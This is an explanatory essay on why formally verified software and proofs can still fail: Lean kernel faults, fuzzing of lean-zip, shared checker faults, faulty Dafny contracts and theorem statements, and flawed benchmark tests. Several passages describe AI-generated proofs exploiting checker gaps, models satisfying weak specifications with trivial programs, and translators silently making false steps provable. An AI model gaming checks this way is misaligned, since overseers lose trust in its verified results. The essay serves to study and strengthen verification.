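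Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks next to the result. But when Trail of Bits had Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, the list included an extra one showing that the proof used native evaluation. A reader who knows to check that list won't be misled by the proof. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

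Banning native evaluation would remove the risk, but some of Lean's most useful procedures for reasoning about machine arithmetic depend on it, and the verification of SymCrypt includes compiled proof procedures in its trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes such uses as generally trustworthy when they are confined to vetted procedures. It warns about unrestricted use, which adds every hand-written replacement for a Lean function, in any library, to the trusted base. Separate checkers can't help here because they have no access to the Lean compiler.

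### When the proof is right and the program still fails

The faults described so far let false statements pass as proved. A program can also go wrong when every theorem about it is true, because something it runs on or alongside fails.

In April 2026 Gopinathan tested this on lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for every file *d* smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression level,

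decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!), the writer describes deleting all the theorems and documentation and giving the remaining code to a Claude agent. He thought the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. He also removed an optional link to the ordinary C version of zlib, so only Lean code remained.

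Claude attacked the library mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Its sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours, covering six parts of the library, including the compressor and the code that unpacks archives. Claude used builds that detect memory errors as they occur, and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

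They found no memory error in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it, one of them in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime's size calculation could exceed the largest number the machine can store and wrap around to a number near zero. The runtime then reserved a tiny block and wrote far more data than it could hold. Every version of Lean released up to then had this bug, so it affected any Lean program that made such a request, verified or not.

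The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's header to learn what is inside. Nobody had proved any theorems about this parser. It accepted the size given in the header without checking it, so a malicious header could make the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. The standard unzip tool compares the stated size with the actual file first.

To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! calls the clean record of the application code the remarkable result, but it isn't clear how much the proofs contributed to it. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, whether or not someone verifies the program. Claude credited the language's type system when it praised the code. The theorem above rules out a different failure, in which a file comes back altered, and fuzzers that look for crashes are not a strong test for that. A comparison with an unverified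 compression library in Lean would have separated the effect of the proofs from that of the language.

An earlier study of C compilers, by Yang and colleagues in 2011, had a similar outcome. They generated random C programs to search for cases where a compiler produces wrong code. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! recounts that they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. This is stronger evidence for proof than the lean-zip result, because the tests looked for the kind of error that the proof excludes.

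In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues studied verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay in agreement, and found bugs there too, mostly at the interfaces between verified and unverified components. Proofs about such systems require assumptions about the network, the disk and the operating system, and these assumptions did not always hold.

Testing can check some of these assumptions. Amazon's engineers did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They proved properties of a simple model of Cedar and wrote the production version separately in Rust, for speed. They then ran both on large numbers of random inputs and looked for differences. The proofs exposed mistakes in the design, and random testing exposed others in the production code, which the proofs did not cover. Random testing can't guarantee that the two versions agree on every input, but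 it tests the code that customers use, along with its compiler and runtime.

### What a second checker buys

Someone who doubts the kernel can check the proof with a second one. This helps less if both kernels are likely to fail on the same proof.

Suppose a flawed proof has a chance *q* of getting past any one checker. If two checkers fail independently, both accept it with probability *q*². For *q* = 1/1,000, that is one in a million. Now suppose that a share *c* of each checker's failures comes from a fault they have in common. The probability that both accept the proof is then roughly

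*cq* + ((1 − *c*)*q*)².

With *c* = 1/4, this is about one in 4,000, roughly 250 times higher than if the checkers failed independently. Adding a third checker with the same shared fault would hardly change the figure, because nearly all of it comes from the first term. Replacing one of the two with a checker designed differently would help more.

Nobody knows how large *c* is for real checkers. Of the four faults (the Collatz fault and Selsam's three), nanoda shared one. Four cases are far too few to estimate *c*, especially when people were looking for faults on purpose, but they do rule out complete independence. Checkers can also share faults because they share ancestry. The checker lean4lean had the Collatz fault because it copied its treatment of new data types from Lean's kernel, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes. It is also written in Lean, so it runs on the same runtime.

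Lean's developers now keep such cases as public tests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows how 19 programs handle a file based on the Collatz exploit. Fifteen reject it. Two accept it: an old version of Lean's kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only parses the file. The other two neither accept nor reject it. Several of the fifteen have names that suggest they descend from the same program, nanoda, so the count probably overstates how many independent checkers reject the file.

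The calculation also assumes that flawed proofs fall into a checker's gaps by accident, but Kumar's proof was made to fit two gaps at once. An author who is searching for faults can succeed only if every checker has a gap that the author can find. If each checker has such a gap with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is one in eight for three checkers and about one in a thousand for ten. The author's chance of success could be lower, since a single proof would have to exploit all the gaps together. Keeping the checkers up to date takes less work than adding more of them, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof.

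### Validating a proof from an untrusted author

Lean's guidance on validation distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This precaution is sensible whatever the model intends, because a system that tries thousands of variations until something passes can find a fault that an honest mathematician would never encounter.

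Lean Language Reference sets out four checks, each stronger than the last:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Look for the check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of the theorem from what the file and its imports declare |
| List the axioms | No part of the argument is unfinished, and nobody has added an axiom or used native evaluation |
| Replay the stored proofs with lean4checker | No code slipped a theorem into the records without the kernel checking it |
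| Run comparator | The proof establishes the exact statement that the reader wrote down beforehand |

Comparator builds the untrusted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to prevent it from tampering with the rest of the machine. It then exports the proof as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox. The export matters because Lean code, unlike the exported data, can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it and can even change what the word "theorem" means in a file.

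Even after all four checks, users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox, and the person who wrote down the statement. When Lean's developers wrote this guidance, comparator could use only the official kernel, so a kernel fault could defeat the strongest check. They have since advised people who deal with malicious proofs to run an up-to-date nanoda as well.

The guidance reserves comparator for high-risk situations such as prize competitions and marketplaces for proofs. This fits poorly with how it treats AI-generated work. If AI systems write most proofs and nobody reads them, malicious input in the guidance's sense is the normal case, and comparator with a second kernel should be the routine check.

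### Proving the checker correct

Since a checker's job has an exact description, people can verify the checker itself. Kumar is one of the creators of Candle, the rival checker behind his company. It reimplements HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. According to *Candle* (2025), the program's developers proved that every fact it exports is valid in that logic, and the proof covers the program down to the machine code that runs.

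Some trust is still needed. Another tool had to check the proof about Candle, and the processor still has to execute the machine code correctly. There is also a limit in principle. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that the logic is consistent has to assume something stronger than that logic. Still, with a proof of this kind, people can read one theorem instead of having to trust thousands of lines of kernel code.

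Lean has further to go. Mario Carneiro and others are working to verify lean4lean, but nested data types, where the Collatz fault lay, are among the last parts still without a formal account. Thomas, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, complains that Lean's logic is in effect "whatever the kernel accepts", and would like a mathematical description that doesn't depend on the kernel. A checker that accepts a proof of False has always failed, but without a full description of the logic it can be harder to say whether a strange definition is legitimate.

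Max has bet his co-author Thomas $256 that within a year a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and occupy at least two experienced Lean programmers for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw could be in Lean or in the statement of the theorem. Thomas also expects more kernel faults, but he thinks experts will spot the exploits sooner, because an exploit has to look normal under every kind of inspection. For instance, the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code. He is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, and AI-written proofs are increasingly enormous.

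Thomas's side of the bet looks a little stronger for faults in the kernel, because they are unusually easy to confirm and repair. A short proof of False shows that something is broken, without any dispute about what anyone intended. After the repair, people can rerun old proofs to see which ones fail. This doesn't help much if a company has already deployed a program because of a false proof, since the harm may come before the recheck. The faults most likely to affect users of verified software are still those in code that nobody has proved anything about, such as lean-zip's parser.

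## How does a wrong specification pass every check?

A wrong specification can get past a checker that has no faults at all, because the checker never sees the intention.

Suppose two programmers submit the same code with the same specification, which says that a function drops the last element of a list. One of them wants this, but the other meant to drop the first element and made a mistake. The verifier receives identical files and approves both, including the one whose programmer wanted something else. No improvement to the verifier could change this, because a program that follows a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input.

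Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, argues that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user meant, because users express their intent informally. Barry Boehm had already distinguished in 1984, as Amster and colleagues recall, between verification (building the product right) and validation (building the right product).

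### Errors in contracts

In Dafny and similar languages, the specification of a function is a contract with two parts. The precondition *P* describes the inputs that the function has to handle, and the postcondition *Q* describes what must be true of the result. To verify a function *f*, Dafny proves that

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds.

An error in either part leaves a perfectly good formula about a different task.

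In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) present CloverBench, about sixty textbook programs in Dafny, each with an English description and a contract. They also made damaged versions of each program, designed so that Dafny would still accept them. Dafny does accept all 182 of the damaged versions that Amster and colleagues later included in their own benchmark. A second source of examples is MBPP-DFY-50, fifty programs that other researchers translated from Python by hand, in which the errors are unintentional.

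One of the damaged CloverBench contracts is so weak that a program could satisfy it by returning zero. Contracts like this are easy to write. For example, if a function should return the absolute value of a number but its contract requires only that the result is not negative, both the correct program and one that always returns zero will verify.

MBPP-DFY-50 contains a subtler case, a function that must report whether a number *n* is a perfect square, such as 9. When the function answers no, the contract requires that no whole number *a* with 0 < *a*² < *n* satisfies *a*² = *n*. This condition always holds, because a number smaller than *n* can't equal *n*. The contract's other condition applies only when the function answers yes, so a program that always answers no, even for 9, meets the whole contract.

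In the extreme case, the contract is vacuous and every program meets it. This happens when preconditions contradict each other, such as *x* > 0 and *x* < 0. No input satisfies the combined precondition *P*(*x*), so "if *P*(*x*) holds, then …" is true for every *x*, regardless of the postcondition. Dafny will therefore accept any result and any postcondition.

A vacuous postcondition is just as permissive. Another function in MBPP-DFY-50 should report whether one list occurs inside another. Its postcondition amounts to "if the list occurs, then true", where the author presumably meant "then the result is true". Since "true" always holds, the condition excludes nothing, and the contract gives Dafny no reason to reject the buggy code that Sun and colleagues print. The last line of that code sets the result to false whatever the search has found, so the function always reports that the list does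 not occur.

A contract can also be correct but cover too few inputs. One CloverBench program swaps two numbers, and a damaged version of its contract has the precondition that the first number is 0. The ordinary swap program still verifies, but a program that copies the second number into the first place and writes 0 in the second would also verify. Given 3 and 5, that program produces 5 and 0 instead of 5 and 3, but the contract doesn't cover that input because its first number isn't 0.

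Authors also restrict inputs by accident. MBPP-DFY-50 has a function that checks whether an array is in order. It is described as working for arrays of any length, but its contract excludes empty ones, which is why Sun and colleagues list it as faulty. Its postcondition has a worse problem. One clause requires the answer yes if the array is in order. The other requires that, if the answer is no, some two elements are out of order. These clauses are logically equivalent, though they look like the two halves of a definition. Neither restricts when the function may answer yes, so a program that always answers yes would verify.

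Some specifications omit a property. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers programs for Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. It gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "create a file at /some/path". The request leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions, so a specification that follows it closely accepts any choice of these.

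An incomplete specification can also allow unwanted side effects. Councilman and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote code that sets one environment variable (a named setting that other programs read) but can overwrite another. The code searches a file for a line that begins with the variable's name and replaces it, so setting `key` can overwrite the line for `keys`. A specification that requires only the right value for `key` would accept this code.

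Languages can guard against some omissions by forbidding whatever a contract doesn't mention. In Dafny, for example, a method may change an existing array only if its contract lists the array among the things it modifies. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 left out such a clause, got an error message from Dafny and then added it. For other properties, the code may do anything the contract doesn't rule out. Sun and colleagues note, for instance, that a contract can require a sorted array but can't easily restrict which sorting algorithm the code uses.

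The CloverBench function `remove_front` should remove the first element of an array *a*, but its contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which in Dafny means every element except the last. For `[7,8,9]`, the contract requires `[7,8]`, but the correct result is `[8,9]`. Code that drops the last element therefore verifies against this contract. The contract is both too weak, because it accepts a wrong result, and too strong, because it rejects the right one. A test on `[5,5,5]` would also miss the error, because the two results are the same only when all the elements are equal.

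Finally, a contract may be too strong. Sun and colleagues illustrate contracts with a function that finds the largest element of an array. The precondition is that the array is not empty, and the result must be an element of the array and at least as large as every other. Without the precondition, the function would have to return an element of an empty array, which is impossible, so Dafny would reject the correct code. This example also shows a limit of the model that Councilman and colleagues use. They expect a good specification to accept every program the user would accept, plus some others, because descriptions leave things out. That accounts for omissions, but a specification can also reject programs the user would accept.

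### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Formal theorems can go wrong in the same ways, with hypotheses in place of preconditions and a conclusion in place of the postcondition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the example of the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. The paper gives three versions of the theorem in Lean for a function *f* and a set *K* of real numbers, and Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

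| Version | Hypotheses | Conclusion | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *K* is compact and not empty; *f* is continuous on *K* | There is an *x* in *K* such that, for every *y* in *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, and it is faithful |
| B | *K* is compact; *f* is continuous on *K* | The same as in A | No |
| C | The same as in A | For every *y* in *K*, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, trivially |

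Version B fails for the empty set. The empty set is compact, and every function on it is continuous, but it contains no *x* at which the function could attain a maximum.

Version C differs from A only in the order of "for every" and "there is". In A, one *x* has to work for all *y*. In C, each *y* may have its own *x*, so choosing *x* = *y* proves the statement without using any of the hypotheses, because *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*y*). The function *f*(*x*) = *x* has no maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 with the endpoints excluded, because every number in the interval has a larger one still below 1. The conclusion of C still holds for this function, so it can't mean that *f* has a maximum.

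B is also the most literal translation of the English sentence, which doesn't say that the set must be nonempty, a condition mathematicians assume without thinking. Anyone who tries to prove B will get stuck on the empty set and discover the missing condition. But C can be proved in a line or two, and the resulting theorem has the right name and mentions compactness and continuity.

Mohammad and Sheikh claim that errors like C are the most likely in practice because the statement remains provable. Provability makes such an error more likely to go undetected, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to commit it.

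### Why proofs expose excess and hide omission

A proof attempt tends to expose a specification that demands too much, because the proof fails, but it hides one that demands too little, because the proof gets easier. For contracts, this follows from the formula the verifier has to prove, since a stronger precondition *P* leaves fewer inputs to cover and a weaker postcondition *Q* leaves less to prove about each of them.

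| Change to a faithful contract | Effect on the proof that the code meets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs | Harder, and perhaps impossible | The largest element of an empty array |
| Stricter postcondition | Harder, and perhaps impossible | A search that must return a position strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Fewer inputs | Never harder | A swap only when the first number is 0 |
| Looser postcondition | Never harder | An absolute value that only has to be non-negative |

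If code meets a contract, it also meets every weaker version of that contract. Weakening a contract can therefore never turn a correct pass into a failure, as long as the verifier can find the proof. Sun and colleagues relied on this when they built CloverBench. Where they damaged only the contract, they always weakened it, because otherwise Dafny might have rejected the result.

Mohammad and Sheikh mechanically altered correct formal statements of theorems, then flagged as suspect any that Lean's automatic methods couldn't prove within a time limit. This caught 62 percent of the statements with a dropped hypothesis, but only 18 to 46 percent of those altered in the other three ways. The direction of this difference is expected, since dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem claim more. The theorem may still be true, which probably explains part of the 38 percent that weren't caught. The figures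 come from a workshop paper and artificial errors, so they are some evidence for the asymmetry but don't measure its size in real work.

One of Mohammad and Sheikh's case studies illustrates the problem better than they realised. It involves a theorem about groups, which are structures where every element has an opposite that cancels it, such as the positive and negative whole numbers and zero under addition. The theorem is that a structure-preserving map between groups never sends two elements to the same place if it sends only the neutral element to the neutral element. A model replaced the group with a monoid, whose elements need not have opposites. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a change of convention that provability cannot reveal.

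But the change makes the theorem false. Strings of letters form a monoid whose operation is joining two strings. Length is a structure-preserving map from strings to whole numbers, because joining two strings adds their lengths. Only the empty string has length 0, yet "cat" and "dog" both have length 3. A serious attempt to prove the altered theorem would therefore have failed and exposed the error.

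A failed proof doesn't by itself show what went wrong. The specification may demand too much, the code may have a bug, or the prover may have run out of time. An excessive demand can also go unnoticed if a program can meet it. For example, a contract may require a stable sort when nobody cares about the order of ties. A capable model will write a stable sort, the proof will succeed, and users will get a slightly slower sort than they needed. Proofs most reliably expose specification errors when no program, or at least not the existing one, can meet the demand.

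### Do wrong assumptions surface?

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof catches mistakes that testing cannot. If the tests and the code share a wrong assumption, testing does not catch it. He writes that proving makes every assumption explicit: "Wrong assumptions surface as proof obligations that cannot be discharged." A proof obligation is a formula that must be proved before the verifier accepts the work.

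He is right about assumptions that the proof needs. Version B of the extreme value theorem assumes that the set is non-empty, and the proof can't be completed until someone states that assumption. The function that finds the largest element also needs a non-empty array. The proof also fails if someone tries to verify code that does remove the front element against the faulty contract for `remove_front`.

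He is also right about many contracts inside a larger verified program, because a function's author may assume the precondition and has to prove the postcondition, while a caller has to do the opposite. Take a sorting function whose contract requires only ascending order. If a program sorts a list of customers and then looks one of them up, it relies on that customer still being in the list, and its proof will fail because the contract doesn't guarantee this. Similarly, a caller of the restricted swap function would have to prove that its first number is 0.

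The reversal can also hide errors. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes a search function in Dafny whose contract guarantees a position strictly between two limits. Nobody has written the function's code yet, so Dafny assumes the contract holds. A caller then searches the list `[42,43]` with the limits 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is contradictory, and Dafny can use it to prove any claim about the result, including that the element found is 45. The contradiction would surface as soon as someone tried to write the function.

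De Moura's claim fails where a specification omits something that no proof needs. Neither the trivial version of the extreme value theorem nor the perfect-square function that always returns "no" has any unproved obligations. In the process De Moura describes, an AI system turns a designer's property into a formal statement, then either finds a proof or discovers that the specification needs revision. But the system can also find a proof of a statement that needed revision. This is most dangerous at the outer edge of a verified program, where the callers are people and unverified software. Those callers don't have to prove anything, so no proof fails when a guarantee is missing.

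Even when an assumption surfaces, the easiest response may be to narrow the specification. The lean-zip theorem, which covers compressing and decompressing a file, applies only to files smaller than about a gigabyte. According to de Moura, the AI agent needed some bound on the data to complete its proof and chose one that was large enough to work, so the limit has nothing to do with compression. He expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit, and that such limits will disappear as the tools improve.

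The episode supports him in one respect, since the theorem now states the limit and users with larger files can see that it doesn't cover them. But a successful proof gives nobody a reason to check the theorem. When a proof fails, its author has a reason to weaken the specification, so authors who respond only to failures will tend to end up with weaker specifications over time.

### Shared misreadings

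A test can pass because it and the code are wrong in the same way. Suppose a programmer reads "remove the front element", takes the front to be the end where new items arrive, and writes code that removes the last element. The same programmer then writes a test that expects `[7,8]` from `[7,8,9]`, and it passes. The test would have caught a typing error or a mistake in the loop, but it can't catch the misreading, because the programmer made the same mistake when choosing the expected answer.

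A formal contract doesn't solve this problem. If the programmer writes the faulty `remove_front` contract as well, the verifier will accept the code for every possible array. The proof covers more inputs than the test, but it still checks the code against the same misunderstanding.

Like a second checker, a second author helps only insofar as the two make different mistakes. If one author writes the code, another writes the specification, and each independently misreads one requirement in 20, they will both misread a requirement in the same way at most once in 400 requirements. If one author writes both from a single reading, a misreading gets through once in 20 requirements. The rate for two real authors falls somewhere in between, because an ambiguous requirement can mislead many people in the same way.

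A model that writes the specification, the code and the proof is probably similar to a single author. It may interpret the requirement one way before it writes anything and use that interpretation in all three. Starting a fresh session for each part removes the shared conversation but not the shared training. The proof doesn't add another interpretation of the requirement, because the prover works from the formal specification and the code. The specification, code and proof can therefore look like three pieces of evidence that agree, even though they all depend on one interpretation of the requirement.

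Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which looks for disagreements among a program's description, contract and code, can't detect when all three overlook the same unusual input. They think this will rarely matter, because models learn from human writing and so tend to understand requirements as people do. They also report that they have not detected the problem in their experiments, but this is weak evidence. They planted errors in one or two of the three parts and left out the case in which all three change consistently, and an error that the method can't detect would not appear in its results anyway.

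The problem is worse when a model derives the specification from the code. In one damaged CloverBench example, the description is "Swap two integers", but the code returns both numbers unchanged and the contract requires exactly that, so Dafny verifies the program. A model that writes contracts for old software can produce the same result without any sabotage if it writes a bug into the contract as intended behaviour, because the verifier will then accept the buggy code as correct.

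Amster and colleagues report that SpecGen and AutoSpec, two systems in which a model proposes specifications for existing code, keep whichever candidates the verifier accepts. This removes specifications that are false of the code. But if the code is buggy, it also removes any correct specification that the code fails to meet, and keeps weak ones that the code happens to satisfy.

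## How often are specifications and tests wrong?

Measured error rates range from about 1 percent to well over half, largely because researchers sampled different things and used different judges. Nearly all the rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. Benchmarks are easy to audit because each problem usually has a description in ordinary language that an auditor can compare with the formal statement or the tests.

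Benchmarks also differ from production software. Often a model has translated thousands of descriptions in one batch, and no customer depends on the result. People probably take more care over a specification for software in use, and users complain when the software does the wrong thing. But such a specification is usually longer, and it has to change when the requirements do. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more, so none of the rates can be applied directly to production systems.

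### Formal statements of mathematics

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of problems that researchers use to test theorem provers in Lean. A model gets credit for a problem if Lean accepts its proof of the formal statement. People keep publishing corrected or converted copies of these collections, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates.

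Programs did most of the checking. They searched each statement for patterns that often cause errors in Lean, then tried to prove that each pattern was harmless there. Subtraction is a typical case, because Lean's natural numbers never go below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. In one problem, the task is to find the whole number *t* from 1 to 6 for which *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is *t* = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In the formal version, 4 − 24 is 0, so the total is 180 and the statement that 2 is the answer is false.

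The programs reported 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings rather than proven errors. In 1,518 of them, for example, the program could not prove that a divisor is never zero. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from one collection by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. Another 398 of the findings come with a machine-checkable certificate, such as values that make the statement false.

| Version | Problems | Findings | Findings with a certificate |
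|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading these counts as error rates, because the versions overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings. ProverBench stands out mainly because its files contain 199 axioms, which a prover could cite without proof. In the other versions, certified findings amount to less than 3 percent of the problems.

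That is a low estimate of the errors, because a certificate can reveal a false or vacuous statement but not a true one that omits part of the problem. The programs aren't given the English description, so they can't detect, for instance, that some versions of a 1983 Olympiad problem include the inequality to be proved but leave out the second half of the question, which is to determine when the two sides are equal.

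The audit found that some formal statements were false and others were too easy to prove. A CombiBench problem takes 997 points in a plane and asks for a proof that the midpoints between them include at least 1,991 different points. An early formal version was false because it did not require the 997 points to be different, so they could all coincide and have a single midpoint. A ProofNet exercise asks for a certain kind of subgroup for some prime number *p*. Its formal version does not require *p* to be prime, and choosing *p* = 1 makes the exercise trivial.

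Another CombiBench problem was vacuous because its formal version didn't exclude zero as a period. The problem concerns an endlessly repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is *N*, and the formal version assumed that no number smaller than *N* is a period. But in Lean zero counts as a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by zero places doesn't change it. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any of the mathematics.

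These errors distort benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified errors, corrected them by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Repairing statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a believable overall score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

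### Translations that compile

Many formal statements now come from autoformalization, in which an AI model translates ordinary language into a formal language. The easiest check on a translation is whether it compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, which doesn't require a proof.

Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and used them to test translation into Lean. They report how many translations compiled and how many of those also had the same meaning as the original. These are the results for three of the models on theorems, examples and exercises:

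| Model | Compiles | Faithful, among those that compile | Compiles and is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 9.8% |
| Goedel 32B | 23.2% | 30.6% | 7.1% |
| Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

Kimina was one of the worst translators in this test, but anyone choosing by compile rate would have picked it. Its translations compiled more often than any other model's, yet over nine in ten of those that compiled were judged unfaithful.

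The judge, CriticLean, was itself a language model. On 200 researcher-labelled translations, it correctly judged 75 percent of the theorem statements and 80 percent of the definitions. That is too inaccurate to rank models a few points apart, but it probably doesn't explain a drop from 27 percent to 2 percent. The translators were also fairly small, openly available models, and the strongest current systems may do much better. Scores were clearly lower on harder items, and the better of two models scored 2.6 percent on about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions.

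Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a way to catch some unfaithful translations into Lean without asking a model whether two texts mean the same thing. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translation must be wrong.

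The method depends on the altered steps being false. Three models judged that 97.8 percent of the steps were false, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts on about 96 percent of a smaller sample.

Cornish and colleagues call this error silent correction. In one example, a step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and draws a false conclusion. Kimina correctly treated *x* as a real number in the true version of the step, but made it a whole number in the false version. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the assumption became impossible and the false step became provable.

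All four translators trained specifically for this work often made such corrections. Goedel refused or broke the fewest true steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder problem sets. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer. The actual rates are probably higher for every system, because the prover fails on some statements and because the translation of a true step can be true but about something else. For example, a translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" would go undetected.

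Some people formalize their requirements to find mistakes in them. If the translator quietly replaces a wrong requirement with one that can be proved, the proof will succeed and the mistake will stay in the English text.

### Why passed work has worse specifications

The large collection of program specifications by Bursuc and colleagues contains a similar mixture of errors. The handful with trivial solutions came from a random sample of the translated specifications. In some, a model had dropped a condition while translating from one language to another, and in others the human-written original had failed to capture the English description. These errors remained even though a model judge had already compared the translations with their sources.

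They then examined roughly 120 programs that had passed, picking five at random for each combination of language and source. About 9 percent of these programs' specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. Where a specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one. This was not cheating, because the program was a correct answer to the task as given.

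Since this sample contains only successes, it doesn't show how many specifications in the whole collection are wrong. The two rates can differ because weak specifications are easier to satisfy. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that 90 percent of specifications are faithful and the rest are too weak. Half of the attempts on the faithful ones pass, and 95 percent of the attempts on the weak ones do. Out of 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over the specifications:

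- 900 are on faithful specifications, and 450 of them pass
- 100 are on weak specifications, and 95 of them pass.

So 545 attempts pass, and only 450 of those, about 83 percent, were checked against a faithful specification. The share of weak specifications has risen from 10 percent to 17 percent, although the verifier made no mistake. In general, if a share *f* of the specifications is faithful, and attempts pass with probability *p* on those and *w* on the weak ones, the faithful share of passed work is

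*fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*w*).

The problem gets worse as the work gets harder. If only one attempt in ten passes on a faithful specification, and the other numbers stay the same, the share of passed work that met a faithful specification falls to 49 percent. That share stays at 90 percent if the work is so easy that 95 percent of attempts pass whether or not the specification is faithful.

Retrying reduces the effect. If a model gets five independent attempts at each specification, about 97 percent of the faithful specifications in the first example end up with a passing program, and the faithful share of passed work rises back to nearly 90 percent. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a model that fails on a hard specification is likely to fail on it again.

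### Tests that reject correct work

Specifications and tests that are too strong are concentrated among the failures, because they reject correct solutions. This affects how to read the best-known audit of a test suite, that of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a repair. The repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the model cannot see.

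OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experienced software engineers audit 1,699 problems from an earlier collection, in which some tests were too specific and some descriptions too vague. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on a second audit, which covered 138 of the 500 problems. At least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

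OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 separate runs, and at least six engineers then reviewed each one. Tests that reject correct repairs are one of the main reasons a capable model would keep failing, so a sample of persistent failures will contain many of them. The audit gives a good answer to the question that prompted it, whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, but it does not show that 59.4 percent of all the tests are bad.

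At least 82 of the 138 problems had such tests, so even if none of the other 362 did, the rate for the whole set is at least 16.4 percent. The true rate may not be much higher, since o3 regularly passed the tests for those 362. But a test that accepts o3's repair could still reject a different, equally good one.

OpenAI recommended that people report results on a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, in the meantime. It estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks in that collection are faulty too. Mathematics collections also contain errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with corrections affecting 42 percent of the problems. A wrong entry in an answer key is both too strong and too weak, because it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one.

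### Tests that accept wrong work

Tests that are too weak make a problem look solved, so examining failures reveals little about them. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, examined the successes on the same 500 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote repairs that passed all the hidden tests for 425 of them (85 percent). A model acting as auditor then tried to write a new test for each that the official repair would pass and Claude's would fail. It succeeded for 134 repairs, nearly a third of the 425.

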